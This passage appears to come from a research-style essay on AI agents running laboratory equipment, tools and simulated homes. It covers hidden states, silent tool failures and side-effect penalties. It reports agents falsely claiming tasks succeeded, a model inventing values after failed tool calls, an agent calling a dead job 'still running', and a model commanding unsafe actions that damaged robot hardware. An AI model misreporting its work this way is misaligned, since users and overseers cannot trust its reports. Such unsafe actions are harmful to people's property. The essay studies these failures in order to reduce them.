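Later the agent realised that it could not tell how far the motor had moved from the number of steps it had commanded. The operator then disclosed the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The software could have changed the voltage, but the researchers had disabled that control for safety. The agent next sent three commands of 2,000 steps each in the same direction. The researchers later compared impurities in the images from before and after and found that the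 tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the width of the 50-nanometre images the agents delivered. The agent still eventually produced an acceptable tip.

An agent that keeps only a record of commands has to estimate its position as x₀ + kN, where x₀ is a known starting position, N is the number of steps, and k is the assumed distance per step. The estimate is fine as long as k is right, but the agent can't tell from N when k is wrong. For these 6,000 steps, the actual distance per step had fallen to about a thousandth of a nanometre. When k is wrong, a longer command increases N, which widens the gap between the estimated and actual positions.

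To record the tip's position, the agent needs a measurement that depends on it. The microscope had no position sensor that the agent could read for these moves, but the images could serve as one. If the same impurities appear before and after a long move, the tip has barely moved. The agent could therefore have inferred the hidden jam from data it already had. Such inferences are possible, since Cheng and colleagues mention an agent on an X-ray instrument that found and corrected an unexpected motor offset.

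### What reasoning can and cannot separate

The difference between the jam and the bent tip can be put in terms of the belief update. Suppose an agent is weighing two explanations, s₁ and s₂. Dividing the update for one by the update for the other gives the new odds between them:

b_new(s₁) ÷ b_new(s₂) = [O(o|s₁,a) ÷ O(o|s₂,a)] × [b̄(s₁) ÷ b̄(s₂)]

The reading affects the odds only through the fraction in the first bracket, which is 1 when both states make the reading equally likely, as with the pump's "OK". If the fraction is 1 for every reading after any sequence of available actions, no experiment using those actions can distinguish the two states. A better model may start with better odds, for example from text about how often tips bend during loading, but more reasoning about the same images can't improve them. The agent then needs another sensor or a person who can look.

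The agent had a useful experiment to test for the jam. In an invented example, it thinks epoxy is four times as likely as a jam. It commands the motor to move 2,000 steps and scans again. The new scan would show the same impurities 95 percent of the time if the motor had jammed, and 2 percent of the time if it was working. Seeing them again multiplies the odds of a jam by 47.5, from 1:4 to about 12:1, which raises its probability from 20 to about 92 percent. But the agent can do this calculation only if it has thought of a jam. Cheng and colleagues note that their agents relied on explanations from the apprenticeship, such as extra points on the apex, dirt or epoxy.

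More reasoning can help an agent think of the right explanation. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on single defects in diamond, which respond to magnetic fields. The agent first has to find the microwave frequency at which a defect resonates. In one project it used the lowest measured point of a scan, which could be slightly off. It avoided fitting a curve because it had misread a note warning that a good fit doesn't prove a resonance exists. The error shifted the signal in later measurements, and the agent did not recognise the cause until a person suggested it.

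The researchers then asked three models to analyse the data available at each of five moments in that project, without giving them any hints. They ran every model 100 times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. In a second test, they asked the models whether a resonance was present in each of 96 measurements, 72 of which contained none.

| Percentage of answers | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
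|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the calibration error, low effort | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Suggested the calibration error, highest effort | 20 | 34 | 49 |
| Reported a resonance that was absent, low effort | 1.4 | 14.8 | 26.9 |
| Reported a resonance that was absent, highest effort | 16.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Newer models and models run at higher effort were generally more likely to think of the hidden error, although GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 55 percent, at the second-highest effort level. They were also more likely to see a signal in noise. When the researchers had each model calculate the expected signal before judging, false resonances fell to between 0 and 3.7 percent at every effort level. In terms of the belief update, the calculation forces the model to work out O before it interprets *o*.

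Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, let agents explore a simulated reactor that deposits thin films, using only pressure and mass readings. One ingredient reacted so slowly that short exposures produced almost no growth, and the agents described it as a slow-growth process. Doubling the simulated operating time from 3,600 to 7,200 seconds didn't help. The researchers then told the agents roughly how much a single layer of material should weigh. With this information, agents discovered the slow reaction in one of three runs. In another, they found more growth but misidentified the process behind it, and in the third they remained stuck. Three runs are few, but they suggest that extra time hadn't helped because the agents had no way of knowing that their mass readings were too low.

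An agent can also stop before taking the measurement that would settle the question. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews tests in which agents looked for the shortest chemical dose that still gives full growth in a simulated film process. The agents almost always reported success, and their growth figures were close to the correct value, but their chosen doses varied widely between runs. Growth in such a process levels off once the dose is long enough, so a good dose and a wasteful one give nearly the same reading. An agent can tell them apart by shortening the dose until growth drops, provided it keeps testing after the first good result.

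### A benchmark with eleven kinds of task

These laboratory studies follow a few runs in detail. *Words to World*, by Dai and colleagues, presents a broader benchmark called W2W-Bench, with 11 task families and 10 to 30 cases for each combination of model and harness. None of the tasks used live equipment, according to the paper's account of its data, although the paper describes them as tests in real physical environments. Nine families ran in simulators or rendered scenes, and two replayed real documents and patient records. The table gives the lowest and highest scores, out of 100, among 12 combinations.

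| Task | Where it took place | What the score measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing a document | Rendered scene | Photos that pass all seven quality checks | 85–95 |
| 3D scanning | Simulated camera and arm | Match with the true surface, within 10 mm | 60–78 |
| Recognising an object | Rendered scene | Right label, with one informative view | 35–80 |
| Questions on a long document | Recorded pages | Correct answers and cited evidence | 53–73 |
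| Diagnosis from vital signs | Recorded patient data | Correct first-choice diagnosis | 45–73 |
| Home control (SimuHome) | Simulated home | Weighted share of requirements met | 45–99 |
| Product video | Rendered scene | Videos with all five shots good enough | 10–70 |
| LEGO building | Simulated arms and bricks | Complete, connected and stable builds | 0–50 |
| Biology laboratory | Simulated laboratory | Weighted sum of six components | 59–85 |
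| Designing a LEGO device | Simulated arms and bricks | Designs that pass every physical test | 0–80 |
| Tabletop games | Simulated table and robot | Share of the maximum game score | 19–46 |

GPT-6 Astra, running in a harness called Pi, scored 99.05 at home control in SimuHome and 10 at LEGO building, but the two scores are on different scales. SimuHome gives partial credit, with weights of 45 for the outcome, 20 for timing, 25 for safety, 10 for recovery and 10 for error-free running. If a task has all five parts and the agent misses one of two deadlines, it loses 10 points out of 110 and still scores about 91. A LEGO build scores zero if even one brick is more than 3 millimetres or 10 degrees out of place, any stud is unconnected or the structure can't stand by itself.

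Partial credit can hide failures that a resident would care about. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, scored 92.4 in the simulated home but missed a timing requirement on nearly half the tasks that had timing requirements.

Scoring probably explains only part of the gap, because the two tasks also differ in what the agent can observe. In the simulated home, the agent can open pages that list each room's temperature and humidity, each device's settings and every scheduled action. Another page gives the rules for how devices change their surroundings, so the agent can look up much of both *s* and P. At the LEGO table, the agent has to judge from camera images whether a stud has slipped into its socket and predict for itself what a push will do.

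Scores also depended on the harness. In the simulated home, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6 with Claude Code and 45.1 with another harness, Factory Droid. Each combination had too few cases for small differences to mean much, but this one is large enough to show that the scores measure the model and harness together.

### Imagined changes and incomplete recoveries

Dai and colleagues list imagined state changes and poor recovery among the common failures. Besides the drifting bricks described earlier, they report a structure that slid by 4.34 millimetres. GPT-6 noticed and corrected its estimate once, but it treated the slide as a single event and kept using the corrected figure while the structure continued to move. In another case, Claude Opus 5 found that the base brick had moved and turned upside down. It put the brick back in the right place but left it upside down and built more layers on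 top.

The models also recovered well at times. GPT-6 retrieved a support brick that had fallen off the platform and adjusted the spacing before continuing. Opus 5 accidentally lifted two assembled bricks by about 30 millimetres, then looked from a second viewpoint, lowered them and freed its gripper. The models didn't take a second look in the failed recoveries, but the paper doesn't test whether requiring one would have prevented the failures.

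Agents were also poor at judging how much evidence they needed. In the object-recognition task, another object could cover part of the target, and the agent could move the camera to see around it. Agents stopped too early on hard cases and kept looking on easy ones, and the number of views they took was not significantly related to how much of the target was covered.

In *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created the simulated home that Dai and colleagues adapted, and measured how feedback affects agents' performance. Their agents could control a device at once or schedule a command for later. An invalid immediate command returns an error, and in over 40 percent of the successful episodes the agent had recovered from such an error. The scheduling tool only confirms that it has registered the plan, and the agent receives no message if a command later fails. GPT-4.1 completed 84 percent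 of feasible immediate requests, but only 34 to 50 percent of feasible scheduled ones.

Seo and colleagues then asked the agent to review its schedule and to check the home after the schedule had run. The agent could read the state of the home in this test, but it corrected at most 18.5 percent of its failures on any type of scheduling task. It recovered more often, in 55 to 67 percent of cases, when the system reported that its commands had failed. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a simulated home with 1,100 tasks, likewise found that 13 models handled direct commands fairly well but automation unreliably.

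### Later models and real robots

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Dai and colleagues ran their tests, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Trials on real robots have also begun to show how far simulation results carry over. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) pairs simulated manipulation tasks with the same tasks on hardware. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of 15 hardware trials on basic placement and alignment, and 10 of the 16 tasks had the same number of successes in simulation and on hardware. Each task had only three trials per setting, so equal counts are weak evidence that the two settings agree.

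*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 published competitors on a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Researchers stopped testing it on real robotic arms after 33 trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe actions and damaged the hardware. Real arms sag, drift out of calibration and miss their targets by varying amounts, and a simulator may leave out all of these errors. Better sensing can make up for some of them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used touch readings to correct its movements, but that precise alignment and planning for consequences remained unreliable.

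Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, tests agents in ten workplace scenarios, such as making milk tea and working a till. In early results, two of the newest models, Fable and Astra, scored zero on physical manipulation, according to the headline of Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！* (2026). The scores alone don't show whether the models misjudged the state of the objects or knew it but moved too clumsily.

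## What happens when a tool reports success and the action failed?

In Seo and colleagues' simulated home, agents recovered from failures more often when the system reported them. Some tools instead report success when an action had no effect or the wrong one. The table shows five ways an agent and its tools can end up with a false account of what a pump did.

| What the pump did | What the tool returned | The likely mistake |
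|---|---|---|
| Moved nothing, because of a blocked line | "OK" | The agent believes that liquid is flowing |
| Filled the wrong flask | "OK" | The agent continues with an empty flask |
| Delivered 3 ml of the 5 ml requested | "OK" | The agent believes that the dose is complete |
| Delivered all 5 ml, but the network lost the reply | A timeout | The agent dispenses again |
| Moved nothing, because the power was off | An error | The agent tells its user that the dose is in the flask |

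When the pump fails and the tool returns "OK", the failure is silent. The tool (here including the driver, wrapper and harness) is at fault, because the agent received no sign of trouble. A timeout can lead to the opposite mistake, where the agent assumes an action failed when it succeeded. Mansoor and colleagues recorded duplicate writes from agents that retried without checking. If the tool returns an error and the agent claims success anyway, the agent is at fault. It has made a *false success report*, a statement that a task is done when it is not.

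An agent can also falsely report success in good faith, by passing on a tool's false "OK". Counting these reports therefore doesn't show whether to fix the tool or the agent. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Failure-Transparent Agents* that tool-using agents "can fail twice", first when a tool fails and again when the agent reports success without the evidence to justify it.

Transcripts are a poor guide to whether the model or the path between the model and the program caused a failure, because they contain the command the model wrote, which may differ from the command that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's command tool altered 12 percent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text before they reached the program. When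 the alteration affected backslashes, 80.7 percent of the calls ran the wrong action and returned no error. Someone judging by the transcripts alone would have blamed the model for 95.1 percent of the failures, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half of them.

### Commands that return success and do nothing

Many command-line programs prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm deleting a file. When an agent runs one of these programs, usually nobody is at a keyboard to answer. Some harnesses close the program's input, so the program reads an end-of-file marker instead of an answer and may use a default. Others leave the input open, and the program waits.

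*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 158 commands that can ask for input, three times each with nobody answering, and then checked whether the requested action had happened. With closed input, it obtained valid results for 156 commands.

| Outcome with closed input | Commands |
|---|---|
| Returned an error | 81 |
| Worked normally | 31 |
| Returned success without doing what was asked | 18 |
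| Hung until stopped | 14 |
| Acted without the confirmation it would have asked for | 12 |

The 18 silent failures, 11.5 percent of the total, include a clean-up command that removed nothing and a delete command that left its files in place. One of the 12 programs that acted without being asked wrote a security key with an empty passphrase. When the researchers instead attached a terminal but typed nothing, 123 of 125 commands hung. Seven of eight widely used harnesses close the input when no terminal is attached.

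The researchers chose these commands because they ask questions, so the 11.5 percent is not the rate at which agents' commands fail silently. When a program asked a question and received no answer, a success code was wrong about 30 percent of the time. Of the 61 commands that finished without an error, 18 had done nothing.

Silent failures are harder to study in records of real use, because a skipped action and a completed one leave the same code in the log. Yang and colleagues examined 107 Claude Code sessions from six developers, containing 52,953 shell commands. Of these commands, 81 hit a time limit, including 27 loops that the agent had written to wait for unfinished work. The agents also issued 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still running.

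In 89,047 public records of agents at work, the researchers found 1,345 calls that were waiting for input. Such calls are rare, since two of the three collections alone contain more than two million shell calls. But the count excludes unanswered questions in harnesses that close the input, because calls there never wait.

The researchers also replayed 123 of the recorded waits from one collection, each in its original software environment, and 70 of the commands waited again. Closing the input ended all 70 waits, and 41 of the commands returned success, but 12 of those 41 (29 percent) had not done their work. This rate is similar to the one from the catalogue, and it comes from commands that agents had actually issued. It applies only to commands that had stopped to prompt for input.

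A harness can also end a program without notifying the agent. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a second agent, called a sub-agent. When a sub-agent started a 150-second job in the harness's background mode, the harness killed the job without notice after two to six seconds, as soon as the sub-agent returned. In a similar test with Codex, the agent said a job was "still running" when it was already dead.

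### Reporting that a program is waiting

Yang and colleagues propose a repair, also called RECEIPT, that keeps the input open and supplies no answer. Ten times a second, it checks the operating system's record of what each part of the running program is waiting for. If the program has waited on the command's own input for a second, with no output and almost no computing, RECEIPT treats it as waiting for an answer. It can then stop the program and send the agent a message that names the program, gives the last line of output as the question, and marks any earlier effects as unverified.

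In tests on 120 commands that wait at a terminal, RECEIPT reported 85 percent of the waits and raised no false alarm on 119 other commands. To see whether the reports help agents, the researchers wrote pairs of tasks with identical instructions. In one task of each pair, the "trap" task, a program asked a question before doing the required work. A script hidden from the agent checked the final state. Five language models each attempted 15 trap tasks three times, for 225 runs with each way of handling the input.

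| Handling of the input | Tasks completed | False success reports |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 153 | 34 |
| Open terminal | 158 | 28 |
| Program interrupted, but no explanation | 162 | 20 |
| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 |

Interrupting the program helps, and telling the agent why helps further. In a repeat of the comparison with identical output connections, the explanation still raised completed tasks from 161 to 174 and cut false success reports from 20 to 8. Results from three additional models were mixed. RECEIPT reduced their false success reports from 33 with closed input to 9, but interruption without an explanation left only 6 and led to 102 completed tasks, compared with 94 for RECEIPT. The output connections differed in those runs, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to assume that every model makes good use of the explanation.

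When a terminal stays open for input, a queued command can be entered as the answer to a question the agent hasn't seen. Terminus 2 is a harness that types the agent's keystrokes into such a terminal. In one task, the agent had queued a command to change folders when a script asked whether to rebuild a database. The harness typed the command as the answer, and the script rebuilt the database. RECEIPT held the command back and showed the agent the question first, and the agent answered no. With RECEIPT, completions on 25 trap tasks rose from 17 to 25.

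RECEIPT addresses only programs that wait for input. A program that returns success for any other reason would go unnoticed, such as a pump driver that counts motor turns even when the pump is blocked.

### Results with something missing

Partial success is harder to catch because some of the result is correct. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, for calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete or altered information without reporting the problem. A language model compared documentation, websites and code to suggest possible faults, and an agent then ran queries to test for each one. Two of the researchers checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 biological databases and similar resources, and confirmed 91 silent failures.

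Of the 91, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers. The BiGG Models database, for example, returned no organism for one metabolic model, although its website displays the organism. A wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. An agent given such a result can't tell whether the information was lost on the way or never recorded.

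In a few cases, the agent had all the information it needed but misread it. For example, it treated one score from ChIP-Atlas, a database of gene regulation, as a general measure of confidence, although the documentation defines it as a logarithm of a statistical error rate. The auditors also noticed that the agent usually told the user about explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might be truncated.

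The auditors tested suspected faults, so the 46 percent figure mainly measures how often their suspicions were right. It is not the share of all calls to scientific tools that fail silently. The audited tools only look up information, and the audit didn't include any equipment.

### Agents that claim success anyway

How an agent reports a failed call depends heavily on whether the tool labels it as a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool never returned a usable value. Sometimes it returned an error or a timeout, and sometimes the status "ok" with a visibly unusable value, such as the word "REDACTED" in brackets. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding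 one.

Of the answers to 688 questions, 14.1 percent were dishonest. None of the 172 answers given after the tool reported an error or a timeout were dishonest. When the tool reported "ok", the rate averaged about 19 percent and reached 45.3 percent for redacted values. In these cases the tool and the model were both at fault, because the status was wrong but the model could see that the result contained no balance. Instructing the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87 percent.

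Some false results give the agent less evidence that something went wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) points out that an agent can work around a timeout, but an old error page or a negative price may arrive in the expected format and be accepted as fact. If the price is wrong but plausible, the result contains no sign of the error.

Agents sometimes claim success after a tool has reported failure. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this a "state false report" in *HINTBench*. In one of their examples, an email tool returns the status "failed" because it can't reach the mail server, and the agent tells the user that the email has gone to all participants. The category also covers an agent that reports uploading five files when the tool reported three successes and two failures.

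HINTBench tests whether a second model can find faults by reading records of agents at work. Researchers deliberately inserted the fault in most of the faulty records, so the benchmark can't show how often tools report success when an action has failed. It contains 596 records. For errors about the state of a task, which include false reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found and correctly classified 47 percent and missed 31 percent. GPT-5.5 found and correctly classified 24 percent and missed 43 percent.

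*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a better idea of how often this happens, based on 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of those, or 36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all conversations. The share of failures that agents claimed were successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

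Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks came with a false claim, compared with 3 percent in telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state of the system independently, which may have reduced false claims, but Advani cautions that this effect can't be separated from other differences between the tasks with only one such setting.

Advani found a higher share, 75.8 percent, among 1,879 failed runs on a benchmark of everyday apps. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes runs in which the agent made no claim. Typically the agent had read data several times, then declared the task complete without trying to change anything, so no tool had falsely reported a change.

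These results seem to conflict with the zero that Sethi and colleagues measured for reported errors. But their model was given a single failed call and one question to answer. An agent partway through a long task may have received its error many steps earlier, or may never have made the call that would have failed. Neither study tests which of these matters more.

### Twenty steps in a row

Small rates of false success add up over a long task. Suppose that each action succeeds 90 percent of the time, and that the tool returns "OK" after every success and after half of the failures. By the belief update, the probability that an action worked, given an "OK", is

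P(success | OK) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.947

So the "OK" raises the probability that the action succeeded from 0.9 to nearly 0.95. But if the agent carries out twenty actions and receives twenty "OK"s, the probability that all twenty actions succeeded is 0.947²⁰, or about 0.34, and on average about one of the "OK"s is false.

Now suppose that the agent takes a second reading after each "OK", which detects 90 percent of the remaining failures and never rejects a success. An action that passes both checks has worked with probability

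0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.994

and the probability that twenty such actions all worked is about 0.90.

The figure of one half is invented. In Yang and colleagues' closed-input tests, 81 commands failed with an error and 18 failed silently, so about 18 percent of those failures were reported as successes. Using 18 percent instead of one half, with no second reading, gives a result of 0.67 for twenty actions.

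The calculation assumes that the actions fail independently. If one blocked line would make all twenty fail, the average number of false "OK"s may stay the same, but they occur in fewer runs, and all twenty actions fail in each of those runs.

The second reading must also detect failures that the tool missed. If it comes from the same count of motor turns as the "OK", it detects none of them, and the probability stays at 0.34 no matter how many times the agent reads it.

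### Is a false report worse than none?

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares misleading feedback with no feedback at all. Agents answered questions by searching a small set of Wikipedia-like pages, with up to eight steps per question. The prompt, the available actions and the model's settings stayed the same, and only the text returned by searches varied between accurate, absent and misleading. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the requested evidence with off-target paragraphs from other pages.

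The tests used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, and FEVER, where the agent judges whether a claim is true. A smaller trial used arithmetic problems and a calculator whose results were off by roughly 10 percent. The HotpotQA scores measure how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task and model | Accurate feedback | No feedback | Misleading feedback |
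|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Misleading feedback was much worse than none in every case. GPT-4o could answer many HotpotQA questions from memory, but it lost almost all of that ability when its searches returned the wrong text. Even when the wrong text came only from pages on related topics that lacked the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, less than half its score without feedback.

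An agent can recover from much of the harm of a false report if it keeps checking and later reports are accurate. In another condition, only the first search was misleading, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it reached with accurate feedback throughout. An agent that stops checking when a tool returns "OK" won't see the later evidence that could correct the error.

### Why listening can hurt

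In theory, free information should never make a decision worse on average. Consider a reasoner who knows how reliable a channel is, meaning that it has the right O. It can always ignore a report and do what it would have done without it, so it will act on the report only when it expects to do better that way. In symbols, with U(a) as the value of the outcome of action *a*:

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

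The left side is what the reasoner expects if it picks the best action after each possible report, and the right side is what it expects if it picks one action regardless of the report. For each report, the best action is at least as good as the one it would have picked without the report, so the same holds for the average over all reports. The guarantee covers only that average, so a particular report can still mislead the reasoner.

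The guarantee fails if the agent is wrong about how reliable the tool is. Suppose an agent answering two-choice questions is right 60 percent of the time on its own, and its tool is right 30 percent of the time. If the agent knows this about the tool, it picks the opposite of whatever the tool returns and is right 70 percent of the time. If it believes the tool is 90 percent reliable, it follows the tool and is right 30 percent of the time, half as often as it would be on its own.

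The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position. The same search tool returned both useful and useless text, and nothing marked the useless text as unreliable. When the agents got no feedback, however, they could tell that they had no evidence and relied on what they already knew.

Telling the agents that feedback might be unreliable improved their scores only modestly. Qwen2.5-7B tended to hedge more in the runs that failed, so it could sound uncertain and still follow the misleading text.

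However, misplaced trust may not be the whole explanation. With misleading feedback, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps rather than settling on a false answer. The theoretical guarantee assumes that an agent gives up nothing by listening, but each search used up one of these agents' few steps. More steps, or an instruction to answer from memory after several useless searches, might have narrowed the gap, though the experiment didn't test either.

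The results are also only indirect evidence about laboratory work, because they come from older models doing question answering and arithmetic, with no physical equipment. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at recognising useless search results. The comparison also makes working without feedback look better than it would with equipment. A language model can know from training who directed a film, but not whether a particular valve closed a minute ago. Without feedback, an agent operating the pump could rely only on how often such commands generally succeed.

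What an agent can do after rejecting a report matters as much as detecting that the report is bad. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each search and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, the filter rejected nearly all of the misleading text and let no measurable amount through, but scores improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made results worse. Similarly, an agent that distrusts an "OK" from a pump gains little unless it can read a flow meter.

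## Why do unreported effects become side effects?

A flow meter can show whether a pump delivered its dose, but not whether the pump also dripped on the balance next to it. Such a drip would be a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that the task doesn't require. People tend to put sensors where the task needs them, so an agent often has good information about its progress but none about its side effects.

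### A goal that covers one thing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but can't list every socket and wall the robot might damage. A goal that covers one aspect of a large environment gives all the others a value of zero, so the robot would do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain on the task.

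Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. They therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment, so that the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone. But "change" is hard to define. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the robot has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the state, since a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

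### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure a change by the options it removes. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s_base)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s_base is the *baseline* state it is compared with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s_base, and β sets how much that deviation counts. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it has a reason to walk round a vase.

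The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γⁿ]

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), n is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes slow routes count for less. With γ = 1, R is the best available probability of ever reaching y. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

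d(s; s_base) = (1/N) · Σ_y max(R(s_base; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Because of the "max", the penalty ignores states that have become easier to reach. The penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, because more states become unreachable. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would be the same in both cases.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent leaves the customer alone. But in another world, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, this second baseline leads it to collect the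 reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that falls off the belt two steps later, the method has to simulate what happens after the action and what happens after doing nothing. Relative reachability with this baseline gave the desired behaviour in all three main test worlds, but the agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

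### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th of them after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

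penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − β · penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s), with scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that expected its operators to switch it off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve.

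The full version of the method produced the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, while relative reachability did so in three when its baseline was a world where the agent had never acted. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough. A broken vase or a jammed crate interferes with so many possible goals that a random sample tends to include some of them.

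### The room and the store

Both formulas assume that the agent can tell which state it is in, but in this invented example it can't. An agent has to cool a room that contains a thermometer. It can vent the heat outdoors, which costs 0.1 in electricity, or into a neighbouring storeroom at no cost. The storeroom has no sensors, and heat vented there permanently spoils the reagents inside. Cooling the room earns a reward of 1, and β is 1.

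There are four true states, since the room can be warm or cool and the stock good or spoiled. If the agent does nothing, the room is warm, the stock is good, and all four states remain reachable. After it vents into the store, the two states with good stock can no longer be reached. With γ = 1, relative reachability is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. But if the agent computes the penalty from its readings, there are only two states, "warm" and "cool", and it can always get from one to the other, so the penalty is zero.

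| Action | Penalty from true states | Penalty from readings | Total with true states | Total with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vent outdoors | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vent into the store | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent that sees only the readings will vent into the store, and a larger β won't change that, because β multiplies zero. The penalty can even make the damage more likely. If venting outdoors left a small permanent mark in a monitored corridor, the agent would be penalized for the mark but not for damaging the reagents, so the penalty would give it a reason to vent into the store, which has no sensors.

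Attainable utility preservation has the same problem if the auxiliary rewards depend only on readings, because both routes lead to the same readings and so receive the same penalty. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary rewards related to the task would still make an agent cautious under partial observation. Here, a reward for delivering usable reagents could make the agent cautious, but only if it had vented into the store during training and later received a lower reward.

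Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, that methods based on reachability or auxiliary goals need a state description good enough to calculate the deviation. They list partly observable settings as an open problem. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), which uses the example of a light behind a closed door, adds that an agent that can never observe a fact will usually not learn how its actions affect it, though there are exceptions.

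### What would have to be added

The agent could use a model of what it doesn't measure. A language model has learned from its training text that heat leaving the room has to go somewhere. The agent can then weight the penalty by its estimated probability of spoilage, p. Venting into the store is worth 1 − 0.5p, so the agent will vent outdoors whenever p is above 0.2. But no reading will correct p, and an agent that doesn't account for the reagents will set it to zero.

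A prior against large interventions requires less knowledge. Amodei and colleagues suggest making the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. In the example, however, a penalty for each unit of heat moved would apply equally to both routes, so it would discourage unnecessary cooling without protecting the store. To protect the store, the prior would have to treat effects on unmonitored places as riskier, and the agent would need to know which places are unmonitored.

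Adding a thermometer to the store isn't enough for relative reachability with γ = 1. The store will cool down again, so every temperature remains reachable and the penalty is still zero. The state has to include the condition of the reagents, so someone must have thought of them. Failing that, a person can tell the agent about the damage afterwards or move the reagents in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe versions of both approaches, in which people penalize effects the agent can't observe or rearrange the surroundings to prevent harm.

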